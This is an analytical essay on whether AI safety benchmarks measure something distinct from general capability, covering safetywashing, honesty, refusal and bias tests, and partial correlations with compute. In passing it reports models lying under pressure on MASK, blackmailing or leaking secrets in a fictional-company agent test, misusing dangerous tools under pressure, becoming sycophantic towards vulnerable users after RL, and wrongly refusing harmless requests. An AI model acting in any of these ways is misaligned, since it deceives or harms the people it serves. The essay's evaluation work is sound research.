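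The two measures also differ less clearly on other tests. RMS calibration error correlated with accuracy at 0.39 on MedQA and 0.48 on PIQA, a test of everyday physical knowledge. The PIQA figure is above the paper's cutoff for a low correlation. After the team rescaled each model's confidence with a single adjustment, the correlations fell to 0.31 and −0.07. Removing accuracy from the formula clearly lowers the correlation, but calibration and accuracy can still be correlated in a given set of models.

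The Brier score is still useful when a developer adjusts one model's confidence without changing its answers. Accuracy then stays the same, so any improvement in the score must come from better confidence estimates. The score is misleading when used to compare the calibration of models with different accuracy.

### What a high correlation leaves open

According to Ren and colleagues, a high correlation means that a benchmark "likely measures capabilities rather than distinct safety attributes". But a safety property can improve as models become more capable. For example, a model may delete the wrong files because it can't follow a long series of steps, and a more capable model may avoid that mistake.

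*LPS-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on long computer tasks, may be a safety benchmark that follows capability. Models that followed instructions better usually also behaved safely more often, both when users made innocent mistakes and when users tried to cause harm. The trend was clearest among proprietary models. The paper suggests that their safety training may be part of the reason, so capability may not fully explain the trend. The paper also leaves out runs in which the model failed to carry out the task, so the result doesn't measure how reliable the models were overall.

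*Safetywashing* accepts that some safety properties improve with capability and compute, and argues that safety researchers should prioritize problems that won't shrink as developers scale up their models. This argument assumes that the benchmark measures a safety property, but the accusation of safetywashing is strongest if the benchmark doesn't. The correlation is the same in both cases, so it can't show whether the benchmark measures a safety property.

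A benchmark can correlate highly with capability across models and still detect a change in one model. Suppose TruthfulQA scores range from 20% to 60% across a panel of models, almost entirely because of differences in capability, and a new training method adds five points to any model's score. The correlation with capability would stay high, but a developer who tested the same model with and without the method would still see the five-point gain.

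*Psychometric Personality Shaping Modulates Capabilities and Safety in Language Models* (2025) proposes giving a model a different personality and checking whether its safety score changes while its MMLU score stays the same. If so, the safety score probably reflects something besides general competence, though that need not be safety.

Ren and colleagues don't trust this defence. They argue that researchers rarely stick to a rule such as "compare only versions of one model" once a benchmark becomes popular. They cite research on image recognition under blur and noise, where early papers used measures that controlled for general accuracy and later papers dropped them. This behaviour is a good reason to design scores that are hard to misuse, but it doesn't affect what the benchmark can measure when used carefully.

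The case against two other benchmarks, QuALITY and GPQA, is weaker. Researchers use both in experiments on scalable oversight, the problem of supervising models that know more than their supervisors. Ren and colleagues found capability correlations of 0.89 and 0.78 and concluded that oversight evaluations are highly liable to safetywashing. But a model's accuracy on these questions isn't a measure of oversight. In a typical experiment, a judge who hasn't read a QuALITY passage might listen to two models argue for different answers, and researchers measure how much more often the judge picks the right answer than without the debate. The questions have to be hard for the judge and easier for the models, so the models' accuracy should correlate with capability. A fair test would correlate the judge's improvement with the models' capability, but Ren and colleagues don't report that correlation.

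The criticism is partly justified when researchers cite a model's higher GPQA score as evidence of progress in oversight, but it doesn't apply to the experiments the datasets were meant for.

### What a low correlation leaves open

A benchmark that gave every model a random score would have a correlation near zero with both capability and compute. So would one on which all models do about equally well. Ren and colleagues say that a low correlation doesn't show that a benchmark is good, and repeat the warning for the bias tests. They also note that MACHIAVELLI scores barely differ from model to model, which a rank correlation can't show.

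This is a problem for the paper's recommendation to design safety benchmarks that don't correlate with capability. If designers try many versions of a test and keep those with the lowest correlations, they will keep some very noisy tests along with some good ones. Keeping tests because their scores rise with compute is the same mistake in reverse.

Researchers can test whether the remaining benchmarks measure something real by checking whether they predict behaviour. Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2026) did this in *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL*, using 11 of the same chat models, from 0.5 billion to 14 billion parameters. They trained each model with reinforcement learning, using another language model to simulate how satisfied a user would be with each reply. Half of the simulated users wanted replies that would harm them, such as encouragement to start smoking.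 The researchers measured how much more harmful each model became with those users than with the rest.

They compared the results with seven safety benchmarks, most of which had low correlations in the 2024 study. The sycophancy test predicted the results best. When a model gave advice as a general chatbot, models that were less sycophantic on the benchmark exploited users less, with a correlation of −0.87. The correlation was −0.57 in political conversations and 0.31, in the wrong direction, when the model acted as a life coach. Most of the other benchmarks predicted little.

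With 11 models, a correlation has to be above about 0.6 to be statistically significant, so the experiment could easily have missed moderate relationships. The link between sycophancy and harm in the chatbot setting is also hard to interpret, because sycophancy follows capability closely and the general capability score predicted that harm slightly better, with a correlation of 0.90. Eshuijs and colleagues call sycophancy the only exception, but a test of discrimination also reached significance twice. Better scores on that test went with less harm from the life coach and more harm in political conversations. Among 21 correlations, at least one significant result by chance would not be surprising.

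The results for model size are clearer. Larger models did less harm as life coaches (−0.84) but more harm as general chatbots (0.81) and in political conversations (0.72). When the researchers changed the chatbot setting step by step to resemble the life coach, the relationship with size reversed. Larger models seemed better both at responding to an explicit statement that a user was vulnerable and at detecting from a user's tone that flattery would work. So a safety score may rise or fall with compute depending on test details that nobody would consider part of the construct.

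### Separating honesty from accuracy

TruthfulQA mostly tests whether a model knows the right answer, though many people have used it as a test of honesty. Early on, larger models repeated misconceptions more often, but by 2024 the correlation between TruthfulQA scores and training compute was 0.83.

Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *The MASK Benchmark*, tried to remove accuracy from the measure in much the same way as RMS calibration error removes it from the Brier score. Several members of the team had also worked on *Safetywashing*. MASK compares what a model says under pressure with what it says when there is no pressure:

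- A neutral prompt asks the model about a fact, such as the US poverty rate in 2020. The researchers ask three times, and for yes-or-no facts add two indirect questions. If the answers agree, they count as the model's belief.
- A pressure prompt gives the model a reason to say something false about the same fact, for example by asking it to write a persuasive press statement.
- If the belief matches the truth, the model is accurate. If its statement under pressure contradicts its belief, it has lied.

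By this definition, a model that gives the wrong poverty rate and sticks to it is inaccurate but honest. The dataset has 1,500 such cases, and contributors trained for the task wrote the pressure prompts by hand.

Across 27 models, training compute correlated with accuracy at 0.873 and with honesty at −0.599. The standard 95% interval for the honesty correlation is about −0.80 to −0.28, although the models come from only five families. Among the well-known models in the study, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B had the lowest rates of lying, at 26.6% and 28.0%, and Grok 2 had the highest, at 63.0%.

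This is good evidence that MASK's honesty score measures something other than accuracy. It is weaker evidence that larger models are less honest, because the score also depends on capability in another way. The score is the share of all cases in which the model didn't lie, and a case where the model has no consistent belief can't count as a lie. Suppose a small model has consistent beliefs in 50% of cases and a large one in 90%, and each lies in 40% of the cases where it has a consistent belief. The small model lies in 20% of all cases and the large one in 36%, so their honesty scores are 80% and 64% even though they are equally prone to lying. *The MASK Benchmark* reports that larger models give consistent answers more often, which probably explains some of the −0.599 correlation.

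Evasive answers also count as not lying. No model in the main comparison was openly honest in more than 46% of cases, which means many high scores include a lot of evasion.

The experiments on single models avoid some of these problems. Adding an instruction to be honest raised the score of the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model by 12.2 points and that of the 13-billion one by 8.8. Adjusting the models' internal activations towards honest answers raised their scores by 6.6 and 13.1 points, respectively. Neither method changes how much pretraining a model has had, so the score can reflect differences unrelated to scale. It isn't clear how much of the gain came from telling the truth and how much from evasion. The automatic scoring was also imperfect, agreeing with manual labels in 86.4% of 150 cases.

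*PropensityBench* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion about agents with access to dangerous tools, describing capability as "largely decoupled" from how often models misuse them. Models that rarely misused the tools under ordinary conditions, such as OpenAI's o3 at 2.2%, did so far more often under pressure, with rates of up to 59.3%. A correlation between compute and a propensity may therefore depend on how much pressure the test applies.

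### Agents and small panels

The 2024 study tested chat models mostly on questions with short answers. Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, ran up to 22 models from nine developers on four benchmarks for agents. They compared the results with the models' average scores on MMLU and GPQA, a composite measure of factual knowledge, and did not use training compute.

Models with more knowledge did better at ordinary work. The composite correlated at 0.60 with success on 40 customer service tasks across 20 models. In a test where a model could blackmail someone or leak secrets at a fictional company, the composite correlated at −0.44 with avoiding these acts across 21 models. If both figures were reliable, they would be strong evidence that this kind of safety is separate from capability, or even in conflict with it.

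The second correlation shrank to −0.16 across 40 models when Wang and colleagues added newer ones, and it was 0.07 among the 19 new models alone. The 95% intervals were −0.85 to 0.09 for the original panel and −0.54 to 0.22 for the larger one. Both include zero, and they overlap so much that the change could be due to chance. The researchers didn't repeat the customer service tasks with the new models, so nobody knows whether the 0.60 would have changed too.

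The audit also shows that a small panel of models can misleadingly suggest that a safety score follows capability. R-Judge tests whether a model can tell safe from unsafe behaviour in records of what agents did. Among the first nine models, the share of safe records that a model correctly called safe had a correlation of 0.85 with MMLU. Among 20 models, the correlation was 0.16.

The standard 95% interval for a correlation of 0.85 across nine models is about 0.43 to 0.97, and 0.16 is well outside it. Such intervals assume that the models are a random sample, which the first nine were not. Researchers also tend to notice and report the most striking correlations in their early data, which are the most likely to shrink.

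The fall from 0.85 to 0.16 applies only to that one way of scoring R-Judge, so whether the benchmark follows capability depends on which score is used. Its official score, F1, still correlated with MMLU at 0.76 across 20 models. F1 combines the share of unsafe records a model finds with how often it is right when it calls a record unsafe, and gives no direct credit for recognising safe ones. A program that called every record unsafe would score 0.69, higher than five of the 21 models with usable results.

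The other example is a trade-off that Wang and colleagues seemed to find among seven models but not among 18. In the smaller group, models that were better at recognising safe records in R-Judge tended to be worse at avoiding harmful tasks in AgentHarm. The correlation was −0.64 among the seven models and 0.02 among the 18. When Wang and colleagues drew random sets of seven from the 18, a quarter of the sets had a correlation of at least 0.5 in one direction or the other, which is about what one would expect from two unrelated scores.

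AgentHarm also has a weakness that could produce a false link with capability. It measures how much of a harmful task an agent completes, so an agent that tries and fails looks safer than one that succeeds. Llama 3.1 8B, one of the smallest and least capable of the 18 models, got the highest safety score. It may have refused the tasks or failed at them, and the score doesn't show which. However, Mistral Nemo did even worse on GPQA and had one of the lower safety scores, so low capability alone doesn't explain the safety scores.

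The audit is exploratory. Wang and colleagues ran each model once per benchmark and planned later stages after seeing earlier results, and no outside party could confirm when they wrote down their predictions. Only five models completed the fourth benchmark, AgentDojo. Wang and colleagues state most of these limits. The paper is more useful because they overturned their own early findings with a larger panel.

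Its most informative comparison is between three models with similar knowledge scores, and it requires no correlation. OpenAI's o3-mini avoided blackmail and leaking in 99% of decisions, xAI's Grok 4.3 in 70%, and DeepSeek-V3 in 19%. Differences in factual knowledge can't explain a gap that large, although the models may still differ in other abilities that matter for agents.

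## Testing whether two benchmarks measure different things

A benchmark that correlates with general capability may measure only general capability, or it may measure a separate ability that improves alongside it. A single correlation is consistent with both. To tell which is true, researchers need to compare several tests at once, including some that measure the same ability and some that share only a format.

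*Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix* (1959), by the psychologists Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske, explains how to test whether two measures capture different traits. A trait is a construct, such as planning ability, and a method is a way of measuring it. Researchers measure every trait with every method and put all the correlations in one table.

### Two abilities in two formats

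Suppose a team wants to know whether planning and factual recall are separate abilities in language models. It writes a multiple-choice test and a written-answer test of each, and has another model grade the written answers. These are the (invented) correlations across a panel of models:

| | Planning, multiple choice | Recall, multiple choice | Planning, written | Recall, written |
|---|---|---|---|---|
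| Planning, multiple choice | (0.85) | | | |
| Recall, multiple choice | 0.50 | (0.85) | | |
| Planning, written | 0.70 | 0.35 | (0.85) | |
| Recall, written | 0.35 | 0.70 | 0.50 | (0.85) |

Each number in brackets is a reliability, the correlation between a test and a new version of it with different questions. Random error keeps reliabilities below 1.

If planning is a separate ability and these tests measure it, three things should be true:

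1. The two planning tests correlate highly even though their formats differ. Here the correlation is 0.70.
2. That correlation is higher than the one between a planning test and a recall test in different formats, which is 0.35.
3. It is also higher than the one between a planning test and a recall test in the same format, which is 0.50.

The last condition is the hardest to meet, because a shared format makes scores more correlated. The difference between 0.50 and 0.35 is a method effect. Some models may be better at choosing between lettered options whatever the subject, and a grader may favour models that write in a certain style.

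In the table, each score has a variance of 1, made up of 0.35 for general ability, 0.35 for the particular ability, 0.15 for the format and 0.15 for random error. The correlation between two tests is the sum of the parts they share. The two planning tests share general ability and the particular ability, so they correlate at 0.70. If the particular ability contributed only 0.10 and the format 0.40, the planning tests would correlate at 0.45, and planning and recall tests in the same format at 0.75. A team with only the two multiple-choice tests might wrongly conclude from the 0.75 that planning and recall are almost the same ability.

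*Coordinates of Capability* (Sakhawat, Islam and colleagues, 2026) proposes treating paraphrases, translations and assigned roles as methods, as well as answer formats, so that researchers can see how far a score depends on the wording of the prompt. The framework is theoretical and excludes arithmetic and code.

### EQ-Bench and MMLU

A simpler check is to correlate models' scores on the new benchmark with their scores on an established one. A high correlation is reassuring if both benchmarks are meant to measure the same thing, but it weakens a claim that the new one measures something else, because the established benchmark already ranks the models in much the same way.

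*EQ-Bench* (Paech, 2023) tests emotional understanding with 60 questions. In each one, a model reads a tense dialogue, such as an argument about a critic's harsh reviews, and rates how strongly a character would feel each of four emotions. The score depends on how close these ratings are to reference answers written for the test.

Paech reported a correlation of 0.97 with MMLU. The appendix lists both scores for 16 models, and recalculating from them also gives 0.97, with a standard 95% interval of about 0.91 to 0.99. The correlation is still 0.94 without the strongest and weakest models.

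Paech argued that this correlation supports the benchmark, because language models have similar architectures and train on broad collections of text, so their emotional understanding should improve along with their other abilities. A short test of emotions could then be a proxy for "broad intelligence". The 0.97 correlation with MMLU is good evidence for that use, and 60 questions are much quicker to run than MMLU's 14,079. But the correlation is poor evidence that EQ-Bench measures emotional understanding in particular, because a 60-question history quiz with the same correlation would be just as good a proxy.

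SECEU is another test of emotional understanding. Like EQ-Bench, it asks for ratings of four emotions, so the two tests share a construct and most of a format. Across the nine models with both scores, their correlation is only about 0.22, or 0.29 after correcting two scores that appear to be swapped in the appendix. With so few models, the 95% interval runs from roughly −0.5 to 0.8. Still, this is the reverse of the pattern that Campbell and Fiske looked for, because EQ-Bench correlates almost perfectly with a multiple-choice test of academic subjects.

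Paech blames SECEU, with some reason. Curie, an early and weak OpenAI model, scored above the human average on it and close to GPT-3.5. SECEU's reference answers were averages of ordinary people's answers, which may have made it hard to separate strong models. However, if SECEU is a bad test, EQ-Bench has no convergent evidence from another test of emotional understanding. Paech also treats EQ-Bench's closer agreement with standard benchmarks as a reason to prefer it to SECEU, but choosing between emotion tests this way favours whichever one is closer to a general capability test.

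Some individual scores suggest that EQ-Bench may measure something MMLU does not. Llama 2 70B and OpenChat 3.5 have similar MMLU scores, 63.0 and 64.3, but score 51.6 and 37.1 on EQ-Bench. Repeated runs of EQ-Bench usually differ by only a point or two, so random variation is unlikely to explain the gap. Llama might understand emotions better. But Paech suspects that some smaller fine-tuned models have overfitted to the kinds of questions in popular benchmarks. If OpenChat is one of them, its MMLU score could be misleading. A second good test of emotional understanding would help to decide between these explanations.

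### Comparing benchmarks by label

Desai and colleagues made a much larger comparison, running their 53 models on 56 benchmarks. Benchmark papers describe their aims in different ways, so the team gave benchmarks with similar aims the same label. Seventeen benchmarks got one of four capability labels (reasoning, knowledge, comprehension and summarization), and 39 got one of seven safety labels, such as bias, ethics or refusal.

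The team analysed 48 of these benchmarks. It dropped four because the best model was hardly ahead of the median one, and four because the rankings seemed to depend on following the required answer format. For example, the bAbI prompt asked for a single word, but 52 of the 1,000 questions required a two-step route, such as "west north", and 47 models got all 52 wrong.

For the remaining benchmarks, the team calculated rank correlations between all pairs. If the labels describe separate abilities, two reasoning benchmarks should correlate more strongly with each other than with a knowledge benchmark. But excluding summarization, which was distinct from the rest, the average correlation between capability benchmarks was the same to two decimal places whether or not they shared a label. In Epoch AI's data, sharing a category had made only a small difference to the correlation.

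Safety benchmarks had the opposite problem, because those with the same label often gave different results. The average correlation between benchmarks with the same label was 0.29 lower for safety than for capability, and many pairs labeled refusal, safety detection or bias had correlations near or below zero. Two tests of "bias" can therefore rank the same models quite differently, so a developer who reports only one may give a misleading picture.

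### One ability or two

Two benchmarks can rank models similarly even though models get different kinds of questions right. Desai and colleagues therefore also analysed answers to individual questions, using 37 benchmarks on which each answer is simply right or wrong. Their method gives each model an ability θ and each question a difficulty b, and predicts that

probability of a right answer = 1 / (1 + e^(−(θ − b)))

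A model whose ability equals the difficulty has a 50% chance, and one that is a unit above it has a 73% chance.

For each pair of benchmarks, the team fitted this formula twice, first with one ability per model for both benchmarks and then with a separate ability for each benchmark. It hid 20% of the answers and checked which version predicted them better. If the benchmarks measure different abilities, the version with two abilities per model should predict better.

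The measure of success was AUC, the chance that the formula gave a randomly chosen right answer a higher probability than a randomly chosen wrong one. A gain of 0.01 means the formula puts about ten more of every thousand such pairs in the correct order.

| Pair of benchmarks | Average gain from using two abilities |
|---|---|
| Both knowledge | 0.002 |
| Both reasoning | 0.016 |
| One knowledge, one reasoning | 0.011 |
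| Both refusal | 0.021 |
| Both over-refusal | 0.010 |
| One refusal, one over-refusal | 0.062 |

Modeling the two tests with separate abilities helped slightly less for a knowledge test and a reasoning test than for two reasoning tests. Like the rank correlations, this result shows no clear boundary between knowledge and reasoning.

Refusal and over-refusal benchmarks much more clearly measure different things. Refusal benchmarks measure whether a model refuses harmful requests, and over-refusal benchmarks measure whether it wrongly refuses harmless ones. Models that did better on one tended to do worse on the other, with an average correlation of −0.42, so neither score can replace the other. A model that refused everything would get a perfect refusal score even though it also refused every harmless request.

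However, the gain of 0.062 may overstate the evidence for two separate traits. A single tendency to refuse would raise one score and lower the other. The formula can't represent this with one ability, because in it higher ability always means more right answers. Desai and colleagues reversed the scores on privacy and unsafe behaviour benchmarks for this reason before comparing them with capability benchmarks, but they don't report reversing over-refusal scores. Reversing the over-refusal scores too would show how much of the gain remains. The correlation of −0.42 is far from −1, so a single tendency probably isn't the whole explanation. Models may also differ in how well they tell harmful requests from harmless ones.

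### The effect of format

To test for method effects, Desai and colleagues used a regression on the reasoning, comprehension and refusal benchmarks to estimate how much sharing a label and sharing a score format each predicted the correlation between two benchmarks. The formats were multiple choice, free answers matched to a reference, and free answers graded by an AI judge. The coefficient was 0.275 for sharing a format and 0.138 for sharing a label. When they grouped the formats into just two categories, AI-judged and everything else, the format coefficient rose to 0.526 and sharing a label had no positive effect.

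These figures call for caution because the refusal benchmarks differ from the others in format as well as subject. All but one use an AI judge, while none of the reasoning or comprehension benchmarks do. The exception is the multiple-choice part of SG-Bench, which ranked models more like other multiple-choice benchmarks than like the other refusal tests. The shared format could explain this. But the model only has to choose between two options, so the test may measure whether it recognises a safe response, not whether it gives one. A single benchmark can't separate these explanations. More multiple-choice refusal tests, and some reasoning tests with an AI judge, would give a fairer comparison.

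The bias benchmarks are closer to Campbell and Fiske's design, because several of them have separate scores for race and gender. If these scores measured racial and gender bias, two gender scores from different benchmarks should correlate more strongly than a race score and a gender score from the same benchmark. Instead, scores from the same benchmark had an average correlation 0.72 higher than scores that shared only a target group.

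Some of that gap may be real, since a model that stereotypes women may well stereotype ethnic minorities too. The benchmarks also define bias differently. For instance, one compares predicted incomes across groups, while another checks whether a model relies on stereotypes. Even so, a "gender bias" score seems to depend much more on the benchmark used than on the type of bias it is meant to measure.

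### Testing the label of one benchmark

Desai and colleagues also tested whether individual benchmarks had the right label. They averaged the absolute values of a benchmark's correlations with tests under a proposed new label, then subtracted the same average for its current label. If a bias test averaged 0.40 with reasoning tests and 0.25 with other bias tests, the difference would be 0.15, which would favour relabelling it as a reasoning test.

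For accuracy on BBQ, the result was 0.15 in favour of reasoning over bias, with a 95% interval of 0.07 to 0.23. A model that picks the stereotyped answer to an ambiguous question may be biased or may have reasoned badly. This matters because BBQ accuracy was the only bias result in the release documents the team checked for GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

BBQ scores are close to reasoning test scores partly because the team averaged accuracy across BBQ's two halves. Accuracy on the half where the text contains the answer closely follows capability, as Ren and colleagues had found. The ambiguous half alone might be a better test of bias.

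The relabelling test is also easy to pass when the tests under the current label are weakly correlated. Many bias benchmarks hardly correlate with one another, so even a moderate correlation with reasoning tests can favour relabelling one of them. Because reasoning and knowledge tests are hard to tell apart by their scores, the result is better evidence that BBQ accuracy behaves like a capability test than that it measures reasoning in particular.

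A fairness test from DecodingTrust had a similar result, 0.14 in favour of knowledge over bias. In this test, a model predicts whether people earn more than $50,000 a year, and the score depends on the gap between groups. A model with more knowledge of real inequality may produce a larger gap and get a worse score. But the team chose knowledge as the alternative after seeing the test's strong correlations with knowledge benchmarks, then tested it on the same data. The finding is therefore weaker than the one for BBQ, where other researchers had suggested the alternative in an earlier study.

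The method doesn't always support relabelling a benchmark. OR-Bench, a test of over-refusal, fitted its own label much better than the labels "reasoning", "knowledge" or "comprehension", with results between −0.62 and −0.52.

### How far these results go

The main results do not depend on old models. The team split the models into those released before October 2024 and those released later. Eight of the nine main findings held in both groups, and the ninth became less certain but stayed in the same direction.

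A larger problem, which the team acknowledges, is that it did not remove the general factor before comparing benchmarks. In the invented example, doubling the spread of general ability across the panel would raise the variance it contributes from 0.35 to 1.40, out of a new total of 2.05. The correlation between the two planning tests would rise from 0.70 to 0.85, and the correlation between planning and recall tests in the same format from 0.50 to 0.76. The gap between these correlations would shrink by about half, even though planning would be as separate from recall as before. With models as varied as these 53, a modest difference between reasoning and knowledge could easily be too small to see in the correlations.

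The testing conditions may also have hidden some of the difference. The team limited multiple-choice answers to five tokens, which left most models no room to write out their reasoning and may have made reasoning tests more like knowledge tests. The team also counted refusals as wrong answers on tests with correct answers. Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused 666 of the 1,000 WMDP questions about dangerous knowledge, so its score there reflects its willingness to answer more than its knowledge.

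Broad labels are another difficulty. "Reasoning" covers school mathematics, legal arguments and deciding whether two database entries describe the same thing. Good tests of different parts of a broad construct may disagree, and for some constructs we should expect them to. The Apgar score for newborn babies, for example, adds up five signs that need not rise and fall together. Desai and colleagues therefore don't treat disagreement between safety benchmarks as proof that any of them is badly made.

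### Two scores from the same questions

Comparing two scores from the same answers avoids many of these problems, because the questions, prompts and format are identical. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, did this with 6,000 factual questions on 42 topics. They work at Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models. Their prompt tells a model that it is better to admit not knowing than to give a wrong answer, and a grading model sorts each response into correct, partly correct, incorrect or not attempted. Two of the resulting scores are:

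- accuracy = correct answers / all questions
- hallucination rate = incorrect answers / all questions not answered correctly

Grok 4 and GPT-5 at high reasoning effort both had an accuracy of 39%. Of the 61 in every 100 questions that each model didn't answer correctly, Grok 4 gave a wrong answer to about 39 and GPT-5 to about 49, for hallucination rates of 64% and 81%. Claude 4.5 Haiku had a much lower accuracy, 16%, but its hallucination rate was only 26%.

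The two scores also relate differently to model size. Among models with public parameter counts, Jackson and colleagues found that accuracy clearly rose with size, but larger models did not consistently hallucinate less. The Decoder, a technology news site, likewise reported that accuracy correlates strongly with size and hallucination rate does not. Jackson and colleagues don't give a correlation for either relationship, so it isn't clear how large the difference is. Their comparison also leaves out closed models such as GPT-5.

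The difference is still good discriminant evidence, because a shared format would normally make two scores more alike, and these diverged anyway. For the October 2026 version of the test, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* lists Claude Fable 5.1 as the most accurate model, at 68%, and Gemini 4 Argon as the one with the lowest hallucination rate, at 4%. Different leaders would be weak evidence on their own, but they fit the earlier pattern.

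It is less certain what the hallucination rate measures. A low rate could mean that a model tends to decline the questions it would get wrong, or just that its developer trained it to decline often, since a model that declined every question would have a rate of 0%. The rate also covers different questions for each model, because it leaves out those the model got right. A strong model is therefore scored mostly on obscure questions, while a weak model is also scored on many easier ones. Agreement with other hallucination tests would help show that the score measures a stable property of models.

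### Distinct abilities that correlate

One objection to this approach is that distinct abilities can be highly correlated. People's left and right legs are almost always close to the same length, but a doctor may still measure both because a difference would matter. The theory of human abilities that Freiesleben recommends as a starting point also predicts some correlation between different abilities.

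The objection is correct. The invented planning and recall tests measure separate abilities by design, yet they correlate at 0.76 in the more varied panel when they share a format. A high correlation therefore doesn't refute the claim that two benchmarks measure different things, but it leaves the claim unproven, because one shared ability would also produce a high correlation.

The higher the correlation between two benchmarks, the less room there is for a separate ability. EQ-Bench and MMLU correlate at 0.97, so a straight line on one score accounts for 94% of the variation in the other. The remaining 6% includes random error and the effects of format as well as any separate emotional understanding. Desai and colleagues found a correlation of 0.57 between CALM, a bias benchmark, and EntityMatching, a reasoning benchmark, which leaves much more variation unexplained. The two benchmarks ranked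 models similarly, but the patterns of individual answers were quite different, and using two abilities instead of one improved predictions of those answers by 0.063, about as much as for refusal and over-refusal.

A low correlation does not prove that two benchmarks measure different things. Two tests of the same ability would correlate at only 0.5 if half the variance in each test's scores came from random error. To show that its benchmark is distinct, a team therefore also has to show that the benchmark is reliable and agrees with other tests of the same construct.

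### What to say before running the test

With enough benchmarks, almost any new test will correlate strongly with some and weakly with others. A team that picks its comparisons after seeing the results can present the high correlations as convergent evidence and the low ones as discriminant evidence. Freiesleben argues that researchers should set out how a construct relates to others before they build the benchmark. Checking those relationships is more practical with language models than with people, because it is easy to run another test on the same models, while human volunteers get tired.

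For a planning benchmark, the team would first need to define planning, identify the other ability that could most easily explain a high score, and include that ability in the comparison. Showing that planning differs from factual recall is much easier than showing that it differs from general reasoning or from following long instructions. The team should then name the tests it will use for planning and for the other ability, with at least two formats for each.

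The predictions need numbers, because nearly all capability tests correlate with each other and predicting only that planning tests will do so is too vague. A better prediction is that the correlation between planning tests in different formats will be at least 0.10 higher than the correlation between planning and reasoning tests in the same format. The team should also say what result would count against its claim, such as a difference near zero with an interval narrow enough to exclude 0.10.

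A study should also fix its panel of models in advance, including the range of training compute and the maximum number of models from one family. Small panels can't reliably distinguish similar correlations. With 53 independent models, the standard 95% interval for a correlation of 0.80 runs from about 0.68 to 0.88. Comparing correlations within the same panel can be somewhat more precise, and averaging over several pairs of tests helps further, but a gap of 0.10 between two individual pairs of tests would still be hard to establish.

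Finally, the team should settle the scoring rules before seeing any results, including how to score refusals, unreadable answers and answers cut off by the length limit. bAbI and WMDP show how much these decisions can change what a score means. The testing doesn't have to be expensive. Desai and colleagues used about 1,050 hours on Nvidia's H200 chips for their full study, and they have published the answers and scores. A team with a new benchmark could run it on some of the same models and compare the results with the published scores.

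## Separating a capability from compute by statistics and by experiment

A benchmark team that chooses its comparison tests well must still account for training compute, because the models in any public panel differ in compute and nearly every score rises with it. The team can remove the effect of compute from the scores statistically, or train models with equal compute.

### The partial correlation

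A partial correlation, which estimates how closely two scores would agree among models with equal compute, needs only three ordinary correlations:

partial correlation = (r_AB − r_AC × r_BC) / √((1 − r_AC²) × (1 − r_BC²))

A and B are the two scores, and C is the logarithm of compute. The product r_AC × r_BC is the correlation between A and B that compute would produce on its own, and the numerator subtracts it from the observed correlation. The denominator rescales the difference because both scores vary less once the effect of compute is removed.

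Suppose two planning tests correlate at 0.85 with each other and at 0.9 each with log compute. Controlling for log compute, the partial correlation between the tests is (0.85 − 0.9 × 0.9) / (1 − 0.9²) = 0.04/0.19, or about 0.21. Compute could account for nearly all of the agreement between the tests.

The partial correlation of 0.21 is also fragile. It would have been 0.32 if the tests had correlated at 0.87 instead of 0.85. With 50 independent models, the standard 95% interval around 0.21 runs from about −0.08 to 0.46.

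### Errors in the compute figure

The formula works only if the compute figures are accurate. In *Statistically Controlling for Confounding Constructs Is Harder than You Think*, Westfall and Yarkoni (2016) illustrate the problem by simulating 120 summer days on which hot weather increased both ice cream sales and deaths in swimming pools. Sales and deaths correlated at 0.49. Controlling for the recorded temperature reduced the correlation to −0.02, close to the true value of zero. But when they controlled instead for people's ratings of how hot it felt, which had a reliability of only 0.40, a correlation of 0.33 remained. They repeated the simulation 10,000 times and found a false link 92% of the time.

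Estimated compute contains error, as the heat ratings did. In the earlier example, the spelling test and the planning test each correlate at 0.9 with true log compute and, because they share nothing else, at 0.81 with each other. Suppose the compute estimates have a reliability of 0.8, meaning that 80% of their variance comes from real differences in compute and the rest is error. Each test then correlates at 0.9 × √0.8, or 0.805, with the estimate. The partial correlation between the tests, controlling for estimated compute, is (0.81 − 0.648)/(1 − 0.648), or about 0.46. Controlling for true compute would give zero.

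Epoch AI's grades for its compute estimates indicate roughly how large this error could be. The table uses the same two tests and a panel in which log compute has a standard deviation of one order of magnitude, close to the spread in the 809 models that Mertens and colleagues studied. It treats the errors as random.

| Grade of estimate | 90% range, either way | Reliability | False partial correlation |
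|---|---|---|---|
| Confident | Factor of 3 | 0.92 | 0.25 |
| Likely | Factor of 10 | 0.73 | 0.53 |
| Speculative | Factor of 31 | 0.55 | 0.66 |

Adding more models makes the estimate more precise but not more accurate, so a false correlation becomes statistically significant more often. Westfall and Yarkoni found that false positives usually become more common as samples grow.

Some of the causes make the FLOP figure itself wrong, and others leave it correct but uninformative:

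- Developers often don't disclose all of their training. Mertens and colleagues counted fine-tuning tokens when they could find them, but most developers don't publish that number. Among models with both figures, including fine-tuning made little difference.
- Reinforcement learning takes computation that the usual formula can miss, because a model may generate many attempts at a problem for each one it learns from.
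- In distillation, a developer trains a model on the outputs of a stronger one. The smaller model benefits from the stronger model's training, but its own FLOP figure doesn't include it.
- Better training data can raise many scores at once without using any more compute.

Some of these errors are systematic. If developers do the most undisclosed reinforcement learning on their newest and strongest models, the compute figures will be too low for the models with the highest scores.

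When researchers have only one measure of a control variable, Westfall and Yarkoni recommend repeating the analysis under a range of assumed reliabilities. For the two planning tests, this means dividing the product and the squares in the formula by the assumed reliability. The partial correlation is 0.21 if the compute figures are perfect, 0.14 if their reliability is 0.98, and about zero if it is 0.95. In a panel with the spread described above, compute figures with a reliability of 0.95 are typically off by a factor of 1.7. Few compute estimates for closed models are that accurate, so the partial correlation of 0.21 is very weak evidence that the tests share anything besides compute.

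### Removing too much

The opposite mistake is to remove differences in the ability a test is meant to measure. Suppose researchers give two reading tests to children aged six to twelve. Older children do better on both, mostly because they have spent more years learning to read. If the researchers remove the effect of age, they also remove most of the real differences in reading skill. They can still find out who reads well for their age, but a low correlation between the two adjusted scores wouldn't show that the tests fail to measure reading.

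Training compute may affect planning in the same way, by making models better at it. Suppose two tests both measure planning, and each correlates at 0.9 with the ability itself. If the compute figures are exact and log compute accounts for 80% of the variation in that ability, the tests correlate at 0.81 with each other and 0.805 with log compute. The partial correlation between the tests, controlling for log compute, is then 0.46.

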